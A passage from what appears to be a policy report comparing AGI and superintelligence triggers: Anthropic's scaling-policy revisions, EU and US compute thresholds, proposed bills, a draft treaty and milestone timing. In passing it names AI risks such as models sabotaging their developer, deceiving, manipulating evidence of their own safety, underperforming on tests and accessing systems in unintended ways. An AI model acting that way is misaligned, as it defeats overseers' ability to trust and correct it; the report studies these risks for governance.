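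A threshold that lists several dangers joined by "or" is also hard to stay below, because a company must rule out every one. Suppose it can confidently rule out each of three dangers for nine models in ten, and its doubts about each are independent. It can then rule out all three for only 73 per cent of models (0.9³). A longer list covers more dangers but leaves more models that the company can't clear.

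Anthropic did not define any level above ASL-4. It said only that systems might rank higher if they could survive concerted human resistance in the long term or fully automate scientific research. Automating all of science is much closer to AGI than anything on the ASL-4 list, so the policy had no test or safeguards for its most general milestone.

### Separating abilities from safeguards

Until October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL-3" both for a set of safeguards and for a model that needed them. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) limited the term ASL to the safeguards, which it divided into a security standard and a deployment standard. Separate "Capability Thresholds" determined which safeguards a model needed.

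The change let Anthropic match its safeguards to the danger. A model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons needed both the security and deployment standards at ASL-3, because a criminal could steal the model or misuse the public product. A model that could automate AI research needed at least ASL-3 security, but not the stricter filters on public use.

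The AI research threshold was new. A model would meet it by being able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or by speeding up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which is how much more computing power a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without better methods. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, multiplying the gains from more computing power (4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and improvements after the main training run (3). Dramatic acceleration meant two years of that progress in one, or 35 × 35, about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

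Anthropic replaced its 2023 threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection. It set no threshold for hacking but promised to assess it further.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) divided the research threshold in two and added a higher one for weapons.

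| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause dramatic acceleration in AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Probably ASL-4 security and deployment |

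The numbering was confusing, since a model that reached AI R&D-4 needed only ASL-3 security. In 2023 a single general level had covered all the dangers, but now two thresholds numbered 4 required different safeguards.

AI R&D-4 is the closest any of these policies came to using a drop-in remote worker as a trigger, but it did not mention cost, supervision or how long the AI would have to do the job. Version 2.0 said that Anthropic would judge whether an AI met the definition by its performance on representative tasks, but version 2.1 left that phrase out of the definition.

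Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This objection applies to any scale of general levels, including Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's, because such a scale is useful to a regulator only if the dangers arrive roughly together. Anthropic had therefore given up on the idea behind general levels almost a year before it removed them from the policy.

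### The threshold Anthropic could not easily rule out

Under versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic had to show that a model was well below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had passed that threshold. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it expected there might be a long period when it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

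Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which was an easier test. This probably stopped working by early 2026, since METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at well above eight hours. Anthropic then had to judge directly whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

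On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying only on those assessments, the company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had already promised such reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

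The sabotage report covered much of what AI R&D-4 would have required anyway. Anthropic had used ASL-3 safeguards for its relevant models since 2025. When it revised its security standard in May of that year, it explained that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage inside the company, not theft of the weights. Crossing the threshold would therefore have added fairly little to its obligations.

AI R&D-5 and CBRN-4 were the expensive thresholds because they pointed to a need for security against states. GovAI pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a higher threshold had been reached, which applies mainly to these two. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 does not list that incentive among its reasons for the change.

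### Why Anthropic dropped the levels

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 statement, Anthropic published version 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can establish whether the model has crossed it. Its example was from biology, not AI research.

Such a zone can arise when a quick test flags most dangerous models but also many harmless ones. Suppose one in five models at some stage is dangerous, and the test flags 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. An unflagged model then has only a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. A flagged model has a 28 per cent chance, which is too high for its developer to ignore but too low to convince a sceptical rival or minister.

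Anthropic took the cautious option and applied the safeguards to its own models despite the ambiguity. But it thought its uncertainty weakened the case it could make to other companies and governments. A vague trigger may therefore still work for a company that is willing to act when in doubt, but it works much less well as a signal to parties who would rather not act. Many supporters of an AGI trigger want it to serve as that signal.

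Anthropic's other main reason was cost. It could afford to meet ASL-3 alone, but thought higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

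The RAND example supports Anthropic's argument less well than it seems to. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4, one level below that in the RAND example, even for AI that automates research. The announcement gives no comparable evidence that a single company could not reach SL4. The policy argues more convincingly that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

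The new policy replaces the old one's levels with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for safeguards it already has, but it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It now prefers to specify what a developer must make a convincing case for, such as that a team backed by a powerful state could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

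| Version | What would require ASL-4 safeguards | What it says about higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A guess: any one of three dangers | Systems that automate all science, or survive concerted resistance, might rank above ASL-4 |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Nothing yet; Anthropic was working on it | No definition |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 | No definition, though AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4 security |
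| 3.0 onwards (from February 2026) | Nothing; the level no longer exists | None |

Version 3.1 contains four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one covers automated research. None covers hacking, although Anthropic had singled it out for investigation in 2024 and its Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in 2026. OpenAI had a threshold for hacking and delayed GPT-6 Astra because of it. A list can evidently omit a danger that its drafters know about, which is one reason to add something broader.

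### Rewording the test for automated research

The threshold for automated research changed most. In version 3.0, Anthropic described it as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic said readers could take this to mean that either AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, it clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of capability progress, which may not double when researchers' productivity does.

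| Version | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | One entry-level remote job, judged on representative tasks | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 2.1 | The same job, as a separate and lower threshold | The same speed, as a separate and higher threshold |
| 3.1 | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, with automation a plausible cause |
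| 3.4 | Unchanged | Twice the expected rate and also twice the fastest sustained rate so far without significant help from AI |

In version 3.1, Anthropic settled the question of cost, which AI R&D-4 had left open. It also set a far higher threshold, moving from replacing one junior researcher to replacing the company's whole research staff.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, also made the speed condition harder to meet. A rate now counts as sustained only if it lasts for at least three generations of models. Suppose Anthropic expects its models to gain 9-fold a year in effective compute without AI's help, and their fastest sustained gain was 12-fold a year. A 100-fold gain in a year would meet the condition in version 3.1, which requires twice the expected rate, or 81-fold (9 × 9). It would not meet the condition in version 3.4, which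 requires twice the fastest sustained rate, or 144-fold (12 × 12).

There is a fair reason for the change, since progress has always been uneven and an unusually good year could otherwise count as an acceleration caused by AI. But Anthropic chooses the baseline and decides when AI's contribution first became significant. It also raised the bar while its own pace was increasing. A rule that outsiders could trust would fix the baseline in advance, as versions 2.0 and 2.1 did with their figure of 35-fold a year.

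Joining the two conditions with "or" has been useful, because a test of whether AI had replaced the researchers would, on its own, have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, where AI was still mostly assisting them.

### The dispute over version 3

Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The published texts give him plenty of support. Anthropic never specified its ASL-4 safeguards, although it said in version 2.1 that it planned to. It dropped the researcher-replacement threshold within weeks of admitting that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. In version 3.1, Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" before full automation, which is a good description of the old AI R&D-4 threshold.

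A complete rewrite probably took longer than two weeks, so the timing does not establish a motive. The policy still covers the danger behind AI R&D-4. The sabotage threshold in version 3.1 applies to AI that a company relies on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. A model could meet that description well before it could do a junior researcher's whole job. The policy is weak in what it requires once a model meets the threshold. Anthropic promises to describe the risk in its reports and expects to keep it low, but does not guarantee that it will.

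Mowshowitz's complaint is strongest on pausing. Under version 2.0, if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would have stopped training models as capable as that one until it was, whatever its rivals did. Under version 3.1, Anthropic's promise to delay depends on what they do.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises for its most capable models |
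|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a similar model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with similar models have strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| Some are close and at least one is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

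The last row probably describes 2026, when several companies had models of similar strength. Doubt about a model used to mean that Anthropic had to add safeguards, but doubt about its competitors now releases it from its promise to delay. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and it did delay training a powerful model this year over security concerns. That delay supports its claim, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to voluntary pauses.

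Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had said so, even if people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 support this. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

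The footnote is only a partial defence, because it set a condition that Anthropic did not claim had been met. In version 3.1, Anthropic describes a world where responsible developers pause and others race ahead, and says that this "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore replaced the rule instead of using its exception. It kept a form of the exception's safeguard. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on the policy, must both approve the report that makes the case for doing so.

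Another reply is that Anthropic still promises a good deal unconditionally. GovAI's list of these promises includes keeping at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it has released, and a public "roadmap" of safety goals on which it grades itself. By April 2026 it had met two of those goals, starting ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were fairly easy to meet, since they required only starting work and writing a report.

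Exact rules have an advantage over goals of this kind because anyone can see when a company breaks them. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, and outsiders could judge it because the original rule set an exact interval.

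### "Highly capable" models

Every version of the policy since 3.1 has kept one broad category, the "highly capable" model. Anthropic applies this label to a model if it concludes that the model crosses the automated research threshold, so the category depends on a single ability even though its name sounds like a general milestone.

The full threshold covers any field where very fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, because it suits current models and is easier to assess. Karnofsky gave similar reasons when he proposed AI research as a proxy for other research. Anthropic adds that automating AI research could make every other danger on its list, and some not on the list, develop very quickly. The safeguards it recommends for the industry at this threshold are correspondingly broad, covering theft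 by the best-resourced states, misuse by insiders including the company's chief executive, and the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. A report on such a model that Anthropic published almost in full would not need a reviewer, since other researchers could check it themselves.

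Anthropic still decides whether the threshold has been crossed, a weakness the arrangement shares with OpenAI's Charter. In April 2026, version 3.2 reduced this weakness by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of any Risk Report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. A review can therefore happen even if Anthropic never calls a model highly capable.

The new consequences would also cost Anthropic much less than security against every state, which should make it less reluctant to declare the threshold reached. In October, Anthropic admitted to investors that it might soon do so, but this is only weak evidence that it has become more candid, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. Under the old policy, however, the same admission about AI R&D-5 would have committed Anthropic to a security standard it had never defined.

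## General milestones in law and treaties

Anthropic can rewrite its thresholds at any time, but statutes are much harder to amend and must also work on companies that would rather not comply. Most laws that need a general trigger therefore rely on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Some bills and draft treaties name superintelligence, but those that would ban it also use a count of operations.

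### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which Springlex's *Article 51* defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models mainly have to document them and respect copyright.

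Under the EU AI Act, stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". activeMind.legal's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to qualify. It can have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This test doesn't require a definition of AGI, but its standard rises as the best models improve, and it doesn't show whether those models are dangerous.

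The Act avoids the need to run that comparison on every model by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. According to EY (2025), the developer can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether the evidence supports this. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk without a notification from its developer.

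Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a developer might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a translation model that can also chat and write code, but does both far worse than the leading models. It would have a reasonable case if it submitted scores showing this. A developer whose model matched the leading models but had excellent safety filters probably would not have one. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if it fails to meet it, it must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

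### Why the EU counts operations

Recital 111, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, calls for thresholds that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risks. It proposes starting with a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, then adjusting it over time and supplementing it with benchmarks.

Compute has practical advantages over a test of ability. The number of training operations is known before training starts and tracks weapons knowledge fairly closely. It also doesn't depend on the harness or on how testers treat cheating, and a model can't lower it by underperforming.

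The threshold's main weakness is that a fixed number becomes a worse guide to ability each year. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that algorithms were becoming 2.8 times as efficient each year and that developers' use of computing power was growing 4.2-fold. At those rates, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10²³ in 2026, less than a twentieth of the threshold, while a developer that used 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would be using about 7 × 10²⁶.

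This is less of a problem under the Act's own definition, because a model equal to the best of 2023 no longer matches the most advanced models. It matters more for absolute dangers, since a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when it costs a twentieth as much to train. The count also excludes the computing power a model uses to reason at length after release. The Commission can change the threshold or classify a particular model that falls below it, but only after it notices the problem.

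### Compute and revenue in American states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027. The table applies the EU and Californian rules to four invented developers of general-purpose models.

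| Training operations | Revenue last year | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | Basic duties only | Not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | Presumed systemic risk | Must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Must also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks |

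The revenue condition sensibly spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a well-funded laboratory that kept a powerful model for its own research could fall into the third row.

The federal government has tried a capability test instead. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify. The secrecy makes the benchmark hard to train for, but it keeps outsiders from knowing what the label means or whether the NSA applied it fairly.

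### American bills that name AGI or superintelligence

Congress has put AGI into law as a subject for planning. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes policy for systems that approach or achieve AGI. The committee must analyse and report, but the act does not trigger any automatic action if such a system appears.

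Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, go further in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their bill, "artificial superintelligence" must have, or be easy to modify to have, all three of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives.
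- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The phrase about easy modification is useful because it would cover a model that lacked only a memory module or better surrounding software. The third characteristic is much harder to apply, because an assessor could use "potentially" and "could plausibly" to include almost any good coding model.

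This wouldn't matter much for now, because the bill's duties do not depend on the definition. Any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the model's code and weights on request. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence appears only in the department's planning work, which would cover options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

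Supporters see testing as the bill's main purpose. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the bill would create an institution able to keep up with a fast-changing field. The institute is a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Starting with a compute threshold makes sense because the government could learn what the dangerous abilities look like before it wrote rules about them. But the department could replace the 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the change, so the number could go out of date.

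Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

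The first half of that definition sets a very low bar for superintelligence, closer to Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale than to the top level. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had already built a banned system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a stricter definition, under which the AI must surpass people in most fields. OpenAI would have a much better defence under that wording. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand, so the drafters would need to resolve the difference between the two definitions.

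The bill's more immediate effect would be a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until the new agency was staffed and had written its rules, developers could not train or modify these systems or deploy unreleased ones. The agency's head would adjust the compute threshold every year, which deals with the drift better than the Hawley–Blumenthal procedure. Defenders argue that safeguards need to come before abilities outrun them, and a pause tied to compute would at least start without an argument about intelligence.

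Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them, though their sponsors could then reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted and the president vetoed a ban, its supporters would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. A narrower proposal may have better prospects. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement, a specific danger that a general milestone could miss.

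### A statement and a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. The accompanying text defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is far stricter than either bill's. Signatories who disagree about today's models can agree on it, and voters can understand it, but an inspector could not use it to decide whether to stop a training run.

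MIRI's draft treaty tries to set a limit that inspectors can measure. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and would track AI chips to check compliance. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, but a country trying to build one would breach it long before succeeding, so it has the longest lead time of any proposal here.

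The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. If algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 2031 would produce a model as capable as one that took about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026, so a cap on compute alone would quickly become less effective. A ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, because a few people with laptops can work on algorithms. The cap would also stop much harmless work. MIRI's researchers accept that the agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets, but think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

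Its political prospects look poor. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued at the UN Security Council in September 2026 against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation.

### Aguirre's three dimensions

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more graduated rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He takes AGI to mean a system that is "autonomous", "general" and "intelligent", and argues that people can benefit from systems strong in one or two of these traits but should be most wary of systems that combine all three. His tiers become stricter as a system combines more of these traits.

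| Tier | Model | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A stronger safety case, and features such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
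| 4 | Uses more than 10²⁷ training operations, or 10²⁰ operations a second when running | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

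GPT-5.5 clearly meets the test for generality, and its GDPval score is good evidence of intelligence. Autonomy is harder to judge. The model's low score on the Remote Labor Index suggests Tier 2, but a regulator worried about loss of control could reasonably treat its results on AISI's hacking tasks as evidence of strong autonomy. The model would then be in Tier 3, and OpenAI would have needed approval before training it.

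The rule that applies before training partly depends on the model's autonomy, which the regulator would have had to predict from earlier models and the planned compute. Whether GPT-5.5 belongs in Tier 4 depends on a compute figure that OpenAI has not published.

The scheme handles some kinds of uneven capability better than an average score does. A narrow but autonomous hacking system that matched expert hackers would be in Tier 2, even if it wrote poor essays. But a tool that excelled at designing pathogens and did nothing without instructions would be only in Tier 1, with no duty before training. Aguirre's tiers fit loss of control better than they fit biological weapons, so a regulator would still need a separate threshold for biological weapons.

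Judged by the five tests for a trigger, the proposals compare as follows.

| Trigger | Can outsiders understand it? | Does it come early enough? | Does it cover diffuse risks? | Is it hard to game? | Does it require a specific action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | The number, but not what it implies | Yes, for large models | Partly | Mostly, though smaller models can catch up | Yes |
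| State compute and revenue rules | Yes | Some duties start only at release | Weakly | A laboratory with no sales avoids the main duties | Yes, mainly disclosure |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compute yes, superintelligence barely | Yes, for testing | Yes, including damage to labour markets | Mostly, for compute | Testing yes, superintelligence no |
| Sanders–Casar ban | The word, but not its legal limits | Possibly too early | Yes | No, because both sides can dispute the definition | Yes, drastic |
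| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Very early | Yes, except harm from existing AI | Depends on finding hidden chips and research | Yes |
| Aguirre's tiers | Fairly well | Only if forecasts are good | Best on loss of control | Ratings of autonomy leave room for dispute | Yes, graduated |

### Super Intelligence as an official name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes the White House's reasoning that the new name conveys what current systems can truly do. The order's full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers systems that make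 predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so it includes spam filters.

The order therefore makes the word useless as a milestone in federal documents, since it would already have been reached. This weakens Toner's suggestion that "superintelligence" could be used where "AGI" had become too vague. Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art. A treaty or contract that uses it will now need its own definition, and probably a clause rejecting the American one.

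The order also ties no duty to capability. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that it imposes no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition, but did not require him to publish it, and only Congress could adopt it. On the day of the deadline, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. Such a rule would regulate what companies call their products, regardless of what the products can do.

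Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day as the order, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It commits each company to having internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. In the wording that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes, these commitments apply to companies training and deploying frontier models, and don't depend on a model reaching any particular level of intelligence.

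One advantage of having no trigger is that the duties start at once, and nobody can delay them by disputing a definition. They also cover models during training, and one addresses models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, as had already happened at Hugging Face. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single testing method and names no common auditor, so two companies could meet it to very different standards. Arnold & Porter thinks regulators might still act against a signatory that broke its public promise, for instance by treating the promise as deceptive.

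Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force days later, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The group is meant to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of Americans. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to write a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. The report would be due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

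The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's statement calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither government has announced a capability level at which it would have to notify the other, so each side will decide for itself what counts as an incident.

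## Testing the candidate triggers on the record

No government has yet enforced a rule tied to AGI, so nobody knows from experience how well one would work. Domain-specific thresholds allow a rough test. AI developers have compared their models with these thresholds since 2023, and by December 2026 they had reported reaching several. A useful general milestone should have been met some months before those reports.

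### What developers have declared

| Date | Developer | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3, for chemical and biological weapons | Applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it needed them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High, hacking | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
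| February 2026 | Anthropic | AI R&D-4, replacing a junior researcher | Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but this was hard to establish |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, hacking | Could not rule it out for GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, hacking | GPT-6 Astra had reached it |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | First chemical and biological threshold | Its models had reached it |
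| September 2026 | Anthropic | Automated AI research | Its models had not reached it |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Automated AI research | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |

Companies usually added safeguards before they were certain a model needed them, as Anthropic's policy required in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need the protections. OpenAI likewise planned as though each new model could reach its High level for hacking before it treated any model as having reached it. Most of the dates therefore show when a company could no longer rule out a danger, which is when a cautious rule should take effect.

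Astra's case moved fastest. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the doubt, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding 25 days later. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file.

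These dates are an imperfect measure because each company judges itself against its own definitions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would provide its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat. The table also leaves out a decision that no threshold required. In April 2026, as Gizmodo notes, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, although its policy had no threshold for hacking.

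### When each general milestone would have been met

The next table compares general milestones with three of those dates. It gives lead time in calendar months, and a negative number means the milestone came too late.

| General milestone | When it was met | Before biology safeguards (May 2025) | Before High in hacking (February 2026) | Before Critical in hacking (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
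| 10²⁵ training operations | About March 2023 | 26 | 35 | 42 |
| Emerging AGI, Level 1 of Google DeepMind's scale | By September 2023 | 20 | 29 | 36 |
| 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | August 2025 | −3 | 6 | 13 |
| Matching professionals on half of GDPval tasks | Between October 2025 and February 2026 | −5 to −9 | 0 to 4 | 7 to 11 |
| Competent AGI, Level 2 | Cannot be decided | | | |
| Index rising at twice its old rate | Cannot be decided | | | |
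| Half of Remote Labor Index projects | Not yet (best score 15.8%) | | | |
| $100 billion in total profit | Not yet | | | |

The first row relies on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. That milestone came before every danger in the table, but the EU adopted its threshold only in 2024, and the resulting duties began in August 2025. As law, the threshold gave no more warning than the index would have. Emerging AGI also came early, but using it as a trigger would have put the chatbots of 2023 under whatever safeguards the rule required.

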